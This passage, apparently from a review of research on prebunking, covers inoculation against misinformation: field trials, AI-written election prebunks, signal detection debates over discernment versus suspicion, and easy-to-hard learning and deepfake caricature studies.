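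YouTube matched the control group to the viewers on demographics, but the viewers had chosen not to skip an advertisement about manipulation, and people who do that may already be better at spotting it. The test headlines were also almost as exaggerated as the examples in the advertisement. One read "Baby formula linked to outbreak of new terrifying disease among helpless infants". The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether the advertisement helps people spot subtler manipulation.

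A newer trial on Instagram used a plain caricature and found a much larger effect. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) tested a 19-second advertisement about emotional manipulation, which used the invented headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer" as its example. The advertisement reached 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34 in February 2025. One to ten days later, some users saw a poll in their feed that showed an invented headline and asked whether it used fearmongering or a false dilemma.

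In the video group, 59.6% of the 403 people who answered chose fearmongering, the correct answer, compared with 38.2% of the 403 in the control group. The gap was 21 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of about 15 to 28. When the team polled both groups again five months later, 66.4% of the video group and 44.0% of the control group answered correctly. Users who had seen the video were also about three times as likely to click a link to learn more about prebunking, though only 0.31% of showings led to a click.

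The gap is large for a 19-second video, and it lasted far longer than inoculation effects usually do in studies such as *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025). But several features of the trial could have inflated the gap.

The most serious problem is the choice of whom to compare. Instagram's advertising system does not allow true random assignment, so the team divided users by birth month and kept the advertisement from people born in April, July or October. That is a sensible substitute, since birth month should not affect how well people spot fearmongering. But among those shown the advertisement, the team polled only users who had watched at least half of it, 12% of those it reached, and compared them with a cross-section of people who had never been shown it. Van der Linden and colleagues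 acknowledge that more motivated users may have selected themselves into the first group. They argue that testing people who had not watched would tell them little, which is fair if the question is whether the video works on its viewers. It leaves open what the campaign did for the other 88%.

Only 0.85% of the video group and 0.34% of the control group answered the poll, and response rates were lower still at five months. The team could not tell whether the same people answered both times, so they could compare groups but not track individuals. Correct answers rose in both groups over the five months, which suggests that the later respondents were a somewhat different set of people.

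The question was crude. It had two options, so guessing would give 50%, and the video group scored about ten points above that while the control group scored about twelve points below. People who had no idea should have split evenly, so something about the poll, perhaps the layout or an unfamiliar term, must have pushed untrained users towards the wrong answer. Viewers who had just watched an advertisement about frightening headlines may have found "fearmongering" the more familiar choice without becoming any harder to frighten. The team could ask only one question because Instagram's poll feature allows no more, and the team lists the lack of any measure of credibility or resistance as a limitation.

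### Naming a trick and resisting it

Both field trials measured whether people could recognize a technique just after a poll had told them to look for one. People scrolling through a feed get no such prompt. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, accept that inoculation improves recognition when researchers ask for it directly, but question whether people then notice the techniques unprompted and scroll past the content. They found that inoculation had limited effect in a feed.

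Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, tried to measure behaviour directly. They showed a 30-second version of the emotional language video as an advertisement on X, then called Twitter, to people who followed accounts with at least one post that other users had flagged as misinformation. In the first of two studies, 0.47% of tweets with links led to unreliable sites in both the video group and the control group. In the second, with about 155,000 users available in each group, the video did not reduce angry or fearful posts.

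The trial was almost certain to find no effect, even if the video had a strong one, because few of the users in its data had seen it. For privacy reasons, X showed advertisements to only a random 30% or so of the accounts the researchers uploaded, and about a quarter of those saw this one. The team estimated that some 7.5% of the sample could have benefited, but nobody knows which users these were. The researchers also showed that they could get statistically significant results in opposite directions by changing the number of hours they analysed, which is a reason to be cautious about field studies that report a single convenient window.

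*Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* (Lewandowsky and Yesilada, 2021) tried a prebunk against persuasive propaganda, a harder test than a poll. Its 591 British participants first watched either a video about bitcoin or a five-minute animation on hasty generalisation, emotional appeals and polarisation. The animation used generic political examples and never mentioned Islam. Everyone then watched a video that the researchers had made in the style of either Islamophobic or radical-Islamist propaganda. Those who had seen the animation rated the propaganda as less reliable and agreed with it less than those who had seen the bitcoin video.

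The same lesson worked against two opposed ideologies, and the team measured agreement as well as reliability, so this is better evidence of resistance than a correct answer in a poll. The result supports caricature only indirectly, because the animation's examples were neutral. The propaganda was also milder than the extremist videos the team had collected from YouTube, with fewer negative emotion words.

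### When AI writes the refutation

In the largest AI prebunking trials, models have written refutations of false claims, not caricatured propaganda. A model's skill at refuting rumours does not show that people would learn anything from its deliberately bad propaganda.

Teams at Caltech and Washington University in St. Louis ran the main experiments, with van der Linden as a co-author. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024) tested prebunks against five rumours about American elections, such as the claim that voter rolls are full of dead people. For each rumour, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet official facts about election security and an article promoting the rumour, adapted from the right-wing site Breitbart, and had it write a short prebunking article. In August 2024, 4,293 registered voters read either a prebunk or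 an unrelated article about remote work, and then all of them read the Breitbart piece.

After the Breitbart article, belief in the rumour, measured from 0 to 10, rose from 4.89 to 5.32 among people who had not read a prebunk and fell from 4.85 to 4.78 among those who had. The protection was weaker a week later but still detectable, and the researchers found no sign of a backlash in either party. Confidence that the national vote would be counted accurately fell less in the prebunked group, but that difference disappeared within a week.

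Results differed by rumour, and the prebunks helped where the articles were persuasive. The voter roll article was the most persuasive, raising belief by a full point among readers who had not seen the prebunk and by 0.05 among those who had. The article on "blue shift", the tendency of late-counted votes to favour Democrats, persuaded nobody, and the prebunk against it had no effect.

Linegar and colleagues also concluded that articles written without human editing worked as well as those that people had helped to shape, but the comparison is weaker than it sounds. The researchers refined their prompt on the voter fraud rumour until the result needed no more edits, then used the same prompt unchanged on the other four. The human-reviewed and automated articles therefore covered different rumours, each tested on about a fifth of the sample, and the team had not preregistered the comparison.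 The experiment does show that one carefully built prompt can produce useful prebunks for new rumours.

The model toned rumours down, whereas a caricature exaggerates them. According to Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation*, Linegar said it took many rounds to get the model to "distill and weaken the claims without repeating them verbatim". Readers saw a shortened, milder version of the rumour with the correction attached. Readers of a caricature might not connect the silly version with the sober article they see later.

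A second experiment in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) compared prebunking articles with chatbot conversations, both generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The chatbot followed a script in which it introduced two rumours in turn, presented the case against each, asked what the person thought and answered questions. Between 24 October and 4 November 2024, 5,432 registered voters received either a prebunk about voter fraud or voter rolls, or AI-written material on a neutral topic. They then read two short published articles that promoted rumours on their assigned subject. After the election, 4,385 of them were surveyed again.

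The prebunks lowered belief in the rumours by 0.32 points out of 10 compared with the neutral material, and by 0.20 at the second survey. They also raised trust in the national count by 0.16 points at first. After the election that gain was too small to distinguish from zero, partly because Republicans became far more trusting once their candidate won.

Chatbots did not clearly reduce belief in rumours more than articles did. But only about a tenth of participants were assigned to read articles, so the study could have missed a modest difference. If articles work as well as chatbots, the information in a prebunk probably matters more than the chance to discuss it.

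The prebunks reduced belief in the unassigned topic by 0.48 points, more than in the one they addressed. Linegar and colleagues see this as a sign of wider resistance. It might be, but participants had read no articles promoting the unassigned topic. The result shows that people became more doubtful of election rumours in general, but not how they would have responded to a new argument for one.

Of all the trials here, these two come closest to McGuire's, because they measured whether people kept a belief after an attack. The attacks were weak, though. In the second experiment, the two articles moved readers who had no prebunk by about 0.19 on the 10-point scale, or roughly 2 points out of 100. The fact-heavy chatbot in the large British experiments moved people by more than 10 points out of 100. The comparison is rough because the issues and audiences differ, but a prebunk that cancels a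 two-point shift may do much less against persuasion five times as strong. The chatbot would also make claims that the prebunk had not mentioned.

### An AI presenter and an awkward result

AI can also present a lesson that people wrote. *Countering Antisemitic Manipulation Online* (2026), from the Polarization and Extremism Research and Innovation Lab (PERIL) at American University, reports the lab's two randomised studies of more than 6,000 American adults. Each of the lab's short videos taught a manipulation technique that recurs in antisemitic propaganda. Some featured a human presenter and others an avatar labelled "AI Generated". Participants then tried to recognise the technique in a new post unrelated to antisemitism.

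The AI presenter taught viewers to recognize manipulation as effectively as the human presenter did, even though they liked and trusted it noticeably less. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to make prebunks cheaply, and it suggests that an AI label need not make a lesson less effective. The study did not test AI-written propaganda, because the avatar only taught the lesson and the manipulation came from existing antisemitic narratives.

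The recognition results were strong. The first study taught people to spot manufactured doubt, which means raising misleading questions about settled facts, and tested them three times.

| Technique and time of test | Correct without a video | Correct after a video |
|---|---|---|
| Manufactured doubt, straight after | 43% | 72% |
| Manufactured doubt, about two weeks later | 58% | 72% |
| Manufactured doubt, about four and a half weeks later | 63% | 75% |
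| Scapegoating | 43% | 73% |
| False causation | 23% | 58% |
| Collective blame | 66% | 87% |

For manufactured doubt, the gap between viewers and people who had seen no video narrowed from 29 points to 12, mostly because those who hadn't seen one improved, probably from taking the test repeatedly. By the last test, 57% of viewers could no longer recall the video, but even they did better than people who had never seen one. A 20-second AI version taught the technique well at first, but its effect held up less well over time than that of the longer videos. PERIL also reports that viewers did not call everything manipulative, though its brief gives no figures for this.

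Scapegoating was the easiest technique to teach in PERIL's study, whereas the YouTube team got its weakest result from its scapegoating video. This may be because fewer than half of PERIL's untrained participants recognised scapegoating, which left plenty of room to improve. How much a lesson helps seems to depend heavily on the posts researchers choose for the test.

PERIL's video on collective blame used the example claim that all Jews are responsible for what the Israeli government does. People who watched it became better at recognising the technique, with 87% correct against 66%, but they also found the antisemitic claim slightly more credible. PERIL got the same result when it retested the video and when it tested a slightly altered script. It found no such effect for its other videos.

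A team that measured only recognition would have judged this video a success and released it. The same could happen with a caricature that teaches people to recognize a trick but also makes its target seem slightly guiltier, so tests would need to measure what people believe afterwards as well as what they can recognize.

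## Do people become more discerning or only more suspicious?

People who play *Bad News* trust fake posts less afterwards, either because they judge posts better or because they have begun to doubt everything. A person who doubts everything will also reject true reports that a vaccine works or that a river is about to flood. Since 2023, psychologists have argued over which change prebunking produces, often by reanalysing the same trials.

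### Separating judgement from suspicion

Both sides use signal detection theory, which the psychologist Tom Stafford traces in *Helping people spot misinformation* to research on radar operators in the Second World War. Operators had to decide whether each blip was an aircraft or static. An operator who said "aircraft" more often would catch more aircraft but also raise more false alarms. The theory measures separately how well operators can tell aircraft from static and how readily they say "aircraft".

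Applied to news, the theory assumes that each post seems more or less likely to be true to a reader, who accepts any post above a personal threshold. True posts seem likelier on average, but the two groups overlap because some true stories sound absurd and some false ones sound sensible. Discrimination is the gap between how likely the average true post seems and how likely the average false one seems. Response bias is the position of the threshold, which determines how inclined the reader is to believe or doubt posts in general.

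Researchers calculate both from two proportions. H is the share of true items that people accept, and F is the share of false items that they accept. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Then:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

A reader who cannot tell true from false at all has a d' of 0, and a higher d' means the reader tells them apart better. A positive c means the reader leans towards doubt, and a negative c towards belief.

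Suppose that before a lesson people accept 70% of true posts and 40% of false ones. Since z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.40) is −0.253, d' is about 0.78. After the lesson they accept 60% of true posts and 30% of false ones. Since z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.30) is −0.524, d' is still about 0.78, and only the threshold for accepting a post has changed.

| | True posts accepted (H) | False posts accepted (F) | d' | c |
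|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| After, if people are only more suspicious | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.78 | +0.14 |
| After, if people are more discerning | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 0 |

In the second row, belief has fallen by ten points for false and true posts alike. Researchers who had looked only at the false posts would report a success.

The harm this does depends on how much of what people later read is false. If half of all posts were false, the stricter readers would make exactly as many mistakes as before. In a feed of 1,000 posts of which 50 were false, their mistakes would rise from 305 to 395, because they would reject 95 more true posts while catching five more false ones. Seabrooke and colleagues argue more generally that most people see more true news than false, so a programme that raises suspicion of true news would probably do net harm at scale.

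People also seem to start out a little too doubtful. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, gathered 303 results from 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news in 298 of those results, usually by a wide margin, but they made more mistakes about true news than about false news in 203.

Suspicion might be more useful against a persuasive chatbot. If a chatbot made 100 claims and 70 were true, roughly the accuracy of the most persuasive models in the large British experiments, the stricter readers in the example would accept 51 instead of 61. That could weaken the persuasion, but they would misjudge 37 claims instead of 33 and be just as hard for an honest adviser to convince. In *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, Gawronski, Nahon and Ng point out that people fall for misinformation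 for different reasons and call for interventions to match. A very credulous person, for example, may need a stricter threshold.

Many trials use a simpler measure, the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false ones. With this measure, greater suspicion can look like better judgement. A trusting reader might accept 92% of true posts and 73% of false ones, a gap of 19 points. If that reader grew more suspicious and accepted 65% and 35%, the gap would widen to 30 points, even though d' would barely change.

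Most prebunking trials ask for ratings from 1 to 7, so researchers calculate H and F using each point on the scale as the threshold, then plot the pairs as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen true post gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination. A d' of 0.78 corresponds to an area of about 0.71. A second index measures response bias from −1, for people who believe everything, to +1, for people who believe nothing.

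### The same trials, analysed again

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, looked for trials of misinformation games that had collected ratings of both true and fake news and whose raw data they could obtain. Five of 41 candidate papers qualified, all from the researchers who had developed the games. Four were about *Bad News*, and the fifth was about *Go Viral!*, a similar five-minute game about COVID-19 misinformation.

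The original papers made little use of some of the true items. Basol and colleagues, for example, mixed three true posts in with 18 fake ones but did not report ratings for the true ones. In the table, an asterisk marks changes that were not statistically significant.

| Trial | People analysed | Discrimination (area), before and after | Response bias, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, first evaluation | 13,564 | 0.88, 0.91 | −0.09, 0.04 |
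| *Bad News*, first randomised trial | 96 | 0.73, 0.75* | 0.07, 0.24 |
| *Tetris* players in the same trial | 102 | 0.70, 0.71* | 0.03, 0.07* |
| *Bad News*, later trial | 58 | 0.88, 0.88* | −0.16, 0.14 |
| *Go Viral!*, first study | 1,771 | 0.89, 0.90 | 0.03, 0.13 |
| *Go Viral!*, second study | 151 | 0.86, 0.89 | 0.05, 0.21 |
| *Tetris* players in the same study | 235 | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.08, 0.11* |

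Players in all of these groups became clearly more suspicious, but their ability to tell true items from fake ones improved only slightly or not at all. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that when the true and fake items were comparable, the games did not improve this ability and mainly led players to rate everything as more false.

That condition about comparable items matters for the first evaluation, the largest trial, where discrimination did improve. Its two true tweets reported well-known news, and players rated them close to the top of the scale before the game began. Players who know that a story is true will go on accepting it however suspicious they become, while their ratings of unfamiliar, invented tweets can fall freely. This ceiling effect widens the gap between the two without any improvement in judgement. The clear gain in the second *Go Viral!* study is also hard to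 credit to the game, because the *Tetris* players improved almost as much.

The developers had noticed some of this. In the later *Bad News* trial, the 58 players' ratings of real news fell from 5.71 to 5.30 on the seven-point scale. In their supplementary material, Maertens and colleagues (2020) call this measure unreliable because it used so few items, and they point to a related study in which ratings of real news rose. Their caution is reasonable, but so few items are an equally poor basis for concluding that a game doesn't affect trust in real news.

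### New trials with more true news

In 2022, four teams of psychology undergraduates at the University of Victoria in Canada set out to repeat the Basol trial, each with its own selection of tweets (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023, *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*). Each team showed people 24 false tweets and eight true ones before and after they played *Bad News* or *Tetris*. The teams used mostly false tweets because they feared a balanced set would weaken the lesson. In total, 353 students finished.

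All four teams replicated the original finding that belief in false tweets fell among *Bad News* players but not among *Tetris* players. But *Bad News* players also believed true tweets less. Pooled across the teams, their ratings dropped by 0.58 standard deviations for false tweets and 0.51 for true ones. Only one team found a significantly larger drop for false tweets (0.64 against 0.36), and that difference was barely significant. An ROC analysis found no effect on players' ability to tell true tweets from false ones. The data were about eight times more likely if the game had no effect on this ability than if it had one.

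The participants were students earning course credit, the teams didn't check whether they were paying attention, and Graham and colleagues added the signal detection analysis after the fact. Still, four teams using different tweets and rating scales got similar results. Participants also tended towards doubt from the start, which was reasonable because three quarters of the tweets they saw were false. A game that makes people more suspicious in that setting would look far worse in an ordinary feed, where less of the content is false.

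The Southampton test with Indian participants had a more specific target, a 2023 trial in which Iyengar and colleagues reported that 1,002 Indian adults discriminated better after playing *Bad News*. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's reanalysis put the improvement at 0.45 standard deviations, by far the best result for the game. Every participant rated the same set of headlines before playing and a second set afterwards. If the second set happened to be easier, scores would have risen even if nobody had learned anything. Researchers usually guard against this by counterbalancing, which means showing half the participants the sets in reverse order.

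Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the design in 2024 with 150 Indian participants and counterbalanced the sets, each with six fake headlines and two true ones. The area under the curve was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after. Response bias did not change reliably either. Suspicion rose a little among the 74 people who saw the headlines in the original order, but not among the 76 who saw them in reverse. Some of the earlier result may therefore have come from the headlines.

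This test alone cannot settle the question. It had no control group, and Seabrooke and colleagues recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.30 standard deviations but not a very small one. They regard the small number of headlines as a major limitation of this kind of trial. With two true and six fake headlines, each person's score depends on 12 comparisons between a true item and a fake one. Participants could continue after only seven and a half minutes, half the game's usual length, and a quarter later failed to pick out the badge for trolling.

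### The reply

Inoculation has better results in pooled analyses that cover more than games. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) combined 42 studies with 42,530 people. Inoculation lowered people's credibility ratings of misinformation by 0.36 standard deviations and raised their ratings of real information by 0.20. Discernment improved by 0.20 in the 12 studies that measured it.

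Lu and colleagues measured discernment by subtraction, which can confuse judgement with suspicion. But suspicion alone can't easily explain why belief in real information rose. Part of the rise may come from prebunks that teach facts. A message telling people that climate scientists agree about global warming will raise belief in true statements about that agreement, whether or not it makes people better at judging news. The effect on belief in real information was indeed larger for climate change than for other subjects. For health, the two available studies found no reliable gain in discernment. Seabrooke and colleagues add that, in the studies both pooled analyses covered, Lu and colleagues also found that inoculation mostly lowered the credibility of real news.

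*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) responded directly to the critics. Sander van der Linden and the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky are among the co-authors. The team reanalysed 33 inoculation experiments with 37,025 people using signal detection theory, so the objection to subtraction does not apply. Their hierarchical model estimated results for people and experiments together, using the pooled data to make the estimates for each one more reliable. Games and videos both improved discrimination between reliable and unreliable news, and neither made people more suspicious of news in general. The team concluded that inoculation could be used widely "without concerns about breeding generalized distrust".

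Stafford, who had followed the dispute from outside, credits the team for preregistering the analysis and publishing its data and code, and says the result moved him back towards thinking that inoculation works. He remains hesitant because all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If the experiments share a flaw, such as using fake news with unrealistically obvious signs of being fake, pooling them would not remove it.

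Another pooled analysis supports the critics. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* is a network meta-analysis, which compares several treatments through the control groups they share. It used individual participants' answers from 30 experiments with 30,530 people. Inoculation changed discrimination (d') by 0.002, with an uncertainty range from −0.13 to 0.14, and shifted the threshold towards doubt by 0.10, with a range from 0.01 to 0.21. Media literacy lessons and an exercise in which people wrote letters to older relatives also made people more sceptical without reliably improving discrimination.

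The inoculation result rests on far fewer people than the headline total. The main analysis included only 729 inoculated people, according to the supporting information. The researchers converted every scale to a choice between true and false, treated middle ratings on scales with an odd number of points as missing, and dropped participants with missing answers. They lost 28% of the sample overall. Inoculation studies probably lost many participants this way, because most *Bad News* trials use a seven-point scale with a middle option.

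### Why the two sides disagree

Who the researchers are explains less of the dispute than one might expect. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reached the opposite conclusion from Simchon and colleagues, though both teams drew on overlapping sets of the developers' own experiments. The critics also have a stake, since the Southampton group favours a rival approach, inductive learning, in which people learn to tell true from false by sorting many examples, without explicit rules. Independence matters more for the new trials, and the two described here, from Victoria and Southampton, found no gain in discrimination.

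Part of the difference may be statistical. In Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's reanalysis, discrimination rose by 0.01 to 0.03 in seven of the eight groups that played a game, while the changes in the five control groups ranged from −0.01 to 0.02. Most of these gains were not significant on their own, and scores based on only a few true items per person are noisy. Pooling tens of thousands of people in one model could reveal a small, real improvement that single trials miss. Seabrooke and colleagues doubt that such a small improvement would be worth much. They make this point about a study of 516 Swedish pupils, whose discrimination rose significantly after the game but by only 0.06 standard deviations.

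The choice of test items probably matters more. Teaching people to notice a cue, such as alarm, improves discrimination only if the cue is more common in the test's false items than in its true ones. People who have learned to distrust alarm will do well when the false posts are alarming and the true ones calm, but worse than before when the reverse holds. The false tweets in the first *Bad News* evaluation each used a trick from the game, which favours the game even if nobody intended that. Seabrooke and colleagues suggest that the game fails to improve discrimination partly because its cues also appear in reputable news, citing evidence that reputable newspapers have published highly polarised coverage. They also note that the game spends little time on what true news looks like.

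The video experiments by Roozenbeek and colleagues raise a related problem because even their neutral posts were invented. Viewers who told these from the manipulative posts had recognised manipulation, but had not shown that they could judge whether a claim was true. Simchon and colleagues measured how well people distinguished reliable from unreliable news, a broader distinction than true versus false, so good results on items like these may have contributed to their estimate. But Simchon and colleagues reported gains for both videos and games, so combining the two cannot fully explain that estimate.

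Most of the evidence on both sides is compatible with a small gain in discrimination, but the findings on suspicion are harder to reconcile. The reanalysis of the games and the Canadian trial found a marked shift towards doubt, whereas Simchon and colleagues found none. Different items, control groups and statistical models could each explain the difference. Until someone runs both methods on the same games with a large and varied set of true news, the safest reading is that games improve discrimination a little at best and can make players more suspicious.

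*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* reports a large study that included an exploratory test of a prebunk about accuracy. The prebunk made people slightly better (by 0.11 standard deviations) at spotting false statements that argue for delaying climate action, and left their judgements of true statements essentially unchanged.

### Feedback and attention to the truth

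If games teach suspicion because players see so little honest news, adding honest examples with answers should help. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), including van der Linden and Roozenbeek, tested this in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*. They accept that inoculation games might make players too sceptical of real news.

In the two laboratory experiments, with 191 and 321 people, everyone rated a set of Twitter posts and then played *Bad News*. Some players then did an exercise. In the first experiment, they rated the reliability of new headlines and chose which of the game's six techniques, if any, each one used. They then learned whether the headline was real or fake, which technique it used and whether their rating had been right. A week later, all the players rated the original posts again, having received no feedback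 on them. Those who had done the exercise were more accurate than those who had not, about both real news and misinformation.

The team then built shorter exercises into *Bad News* and a sister game, *Harmony Square*, and collected ratings from players online. These four studies were weaker because the researchers compared players from different periods instead of randomly assigning them. Feedback improved discernment, mainly because players became better at recognising real news.

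Leder and colleagues call the improvement substantial, but an ROC analysis that Seabrooke and colleagues list found a smaller one in the *Bad News* surveys. In the largest survey, with 2,558 players, discrimination rose by 0.06 standard deviations with feedback and fell by 0.05 without it, though the fall was not reliable. Suspicion rose by 0.16 with feedback and 0.35 without. A later version did better, raising discrimination by 0.19 and making players slightly less suspicious. Seabrooke and colleagues regard effects of this size as negligible. Feedback looks more useful for limiting suspicion than for making judgement much sharper.

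Motivation may matter as much as instruction. In the network meta-analysis, only paying people for correct answers reliably improved discrimination, raising d' by 0.20 while barely changing the threshold. Evidently, some people could judge news better but don't usually make the effort. Accuracy prompts, which briefly remind people to consider whether something is true, are a cheaper way to encourage that effort, but on their own they produced no reliable gain in that analysis.

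Accuracy prompts may still help when a lesson alone does not. Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024), in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, tested inoculation against emotional manipulation with headlines that varied in both truth and emotional tone. The lesson made people better at recognising emotional manipulation, but they got better at telling true headlines from false ones only when the researchers paired it with an accuracy prompt.

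This result matters for caricatured doses because emotional excess is what a caricature shows most clearly. Someone who learns from the shouting leaflet about Marrowby's cycling club may become quicker to notice outrage. But a shopkeeper on Ferry Road who has just lost her lease might post a furious complaint about the rents that is entirely true, and a calm message could contain invented sales figures from another town. To judge either one, a reader has to consider whether its claims are right rather than how it sounds.

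## Does practice on obvious manipulation help against subtle manipulation?

The central question about caricatured doses is whether practice on obvious propaganda, such as the crude leaflet about Ferry Road, helps people resist subtler manipulation by a polite chatbot. No trial has answered this directly, so the evidence comes from neighbouring fields, mainly the psychology of learning and attempts to train people to spot faked pictures. Some of it favours starting with obvious cases, provided they have the same giveaway as the subtle ones.

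### Starting with easy cases

In 1952, the psychologist Douglas Lawrence reported that animals learn a difficult distinction faster if they start with an easy one. Suppose an animal gets food for choosing the darker of two rectangles. If both are similar shades of grey, it makes little progress. If it starts with a black and a white rectangle and then moves on to the greys, it learns the greys much faster, even though it gets the same total amount of training and spends less of it on greys. Psychologists call this transfer along a continuum, or the easy-to-hard effect.

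McLaren and Suret (2000) showed the effect in people in *Transfer Along a Continuum*. They blended each of four pairs of similar faces into a series of 11 pictures, which changed in equal steps from one face to the other. Forty Cambridge students and graduates had to learn which of two keys went with which picture, with feedback after each attempt. Half began with pictures 3 and 9 of each series, and the rest with 5 and 7, which are harder to tell apart. After 40 attempts, both groups practised on 5 and 7 for another 40, then took a test on those pictures without feedback. The people who had started with the easy pictures did better, although they had had half as much practice on the tested pictures.

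McLaren and Suret explain this by overlap. Two similar pictures share most of their features, so whatever a learner associates with one also becomes associated with the other. Less similar pictures share fewer features, so the learner soon links each answer to features that distinguish them, and those features still help with the harder pictures in between. Lawrence's own explanation was that an easy problem draws the learner's attention to the feature that matters. On either account, a caricature could work by showing unsupported blame at its plainest, so that people then recognise weaker versions.

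The benefit of easy examples disappeared in a second experiment, where another 40 people only watched the pictures for two seconds each, without choosing a key or getting feedback, before practising on the hard pair. Those who had watched the easy pictures did no better than those who had watched the hard ones, and if anything slightly worse. Reading a ridiculous leaflet and laughing at it is more like the second experiment than the first. To get the easy-to-hard benefit, people would probably have to judge examples for themselves and find out whether they were right.

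The easy and hard cases must also lie on the same scale. The Ferry Road caricature differs from an honest leaflet in at least two ways: it is loud, and it blames people without evidence. Someone who has to separate it from a calm notice about the Saturday closure can succeed by looking for capital letters, and the feedback will confirm that method every time. But that method will be useless against the chatbot's message, which has no capital letters. A better exercise would set the caricature beside an equally loud leaflet that blames the landlord for raising the rents, so that only the evidence for the blame separates them. Each later pair could be quieter, until people were comparing the subtle message with a fair one.

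That would follow Lawrence's method, but propaganda differs from these experiments more than the design suggests. McLaren and Suret's hard pictures came from the same faces as their easy ones. To apply a lesson from Marrowby's cyclists to another town's scapegoat, people would have to generalize further than those participants did. The groups were also small, with 20 people each.

### Exaggeration as a viewing aid

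There is also evidence for caricature in the ordinary sense. In *Deepfake Caricatures*, Fosco, Josephs and colleagues (2022) cite research suggesting that people remember faces by how they differ from an average face. An artist who exaggerates those differences can make a face easier to recognise. The team wondered whether exaggeration could also help people recognise deepfakes (videos or images fabricated or altered by AI).

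Researchers asked online workers to paint over the parts of fake videos that looked wrong, collecting about 20,000 annotations on 1,800 videos. They used these annotations to train a model to predict where people would notice flaws, such as an unnatural movement around the mouth. The model then magnified the movement in those places, which made fake faces ripple and warp but left genuine videos unchanged.

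In the main comparison, people judged 50 difficult deepfakes and 50 real videos. Those with no help identified 53% of the fakes, those with a text label 78%, and those with caricatures 94%. In a separate test, caricatures helped by 14 percentage points even when people saw a video for less than a third of a second, and by 43 points when they saw it for five seconds.

*Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility to Deepfakes* (Josephs, Fosco and Oliva, 2024) repeated this on a larger scale, with 180 people in each version of the task. Without help, people caught 73.3% of fakes under good conditions and fewer when the videos were brief, blurry or competing with another task. With caricatures, they caught 92.6% to 95.1% under all conditions. Another 298 people judged videos, saw either a text verdict or a caricature, and could then change their minds. The two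 aids worked equally well on easy fakes, but on harder ones the caricature led to more correct answers because people were more willing to revise their first judgement after seeing it.

This is the most impressive result for exaggeration in the neighbouring evidence, but it concerns a different use of exaggeration, because the caricature was a distorted copy of the video the person was judging. A machine had already detected the fake, and the rippling face showed viewers the result. In the larger study the researchers supplied the correct answers, so the "model" never made a mistake. Neither team reports whether people who had watched caricatures became better at spotting ordinary deepfakes afterwards. Josephs and colleagues deliberately showed the two kinds of video to different people, because they worried that anyone who saw both would change their threshold for calling a video fake. This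 was a sensible precaution for their study, but it left unmeasured the effect that someone designing a caricatured dose would most need to know about.

The closest equivalent for propaganda would be a browser tool that rewrites a suspicious message with its manipulation exaggerated. A reader of the chatbot's gentle question about the cycling club would see "THE CYCLING CLUB SHUT OUR SHOPS" beside it. That might well help the reader at the time, but the software would already have to recognise the manipulation, and nothing in the deepfake studies indicates that readers would manage better once they stopped using it.

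### The case for subtle examples

An earlier experiment seems to favour the opposite approach. For *Human detection of machine manipulated media*, Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2019) built a website called Deep Angel, where an AI system erased objects from photographs and filled in the background. Visitors saw an altered photograph beside an unaltered one and guessed which had something missing. The site then showed them the answer. It collected 242,216 guesses from 16,542 IP addresses between August 2018 and May 2019.

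Among people who saw at least ten pairs, accuracy rose from 78% on the first to 88% on the tenth, in an average of 74 seconds, and then levelled off. The site chose the images at random, so easier later images cannot explain the improvement. Groh and colleagues also wrote that people "appear to learn best from the most subtle manipulations", which would weaken the case for practising on caricatures.

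The claim that people learn faster from subtler alterations has weak support. It depends mainly on entropy, a measure of an image's visual variety. Accuracy rose faster on low-entropy images, where Groh and colleagues expected alterations to be less stark. They also expected alterations to be subtler when the erased area was small, but accuracy rose more slowly on those images than on images with large erased areas. That difference was only marginally significant. When a third party rated the alterations by eye, accuracy rose from 75% to 83% on the convincing ones and from 82% to 94% on the clumsy ones, with no reliable difference in how fast people learned.

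A deeper limitation is that everyone saw a random mixture of subtle and clumsy alterations, so the analysis shows which images people became better at judging but not which images taught them. Finding that out would require one group that practised only on clumsy alterations and another that practised only on subtle ones, with the same test for both. The experiment is good evidence that quick feedback on realistic fakes improves detection of more fakes from the same system, but it provides little evidence about the order in which to present them.

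### Learning one forger's habits

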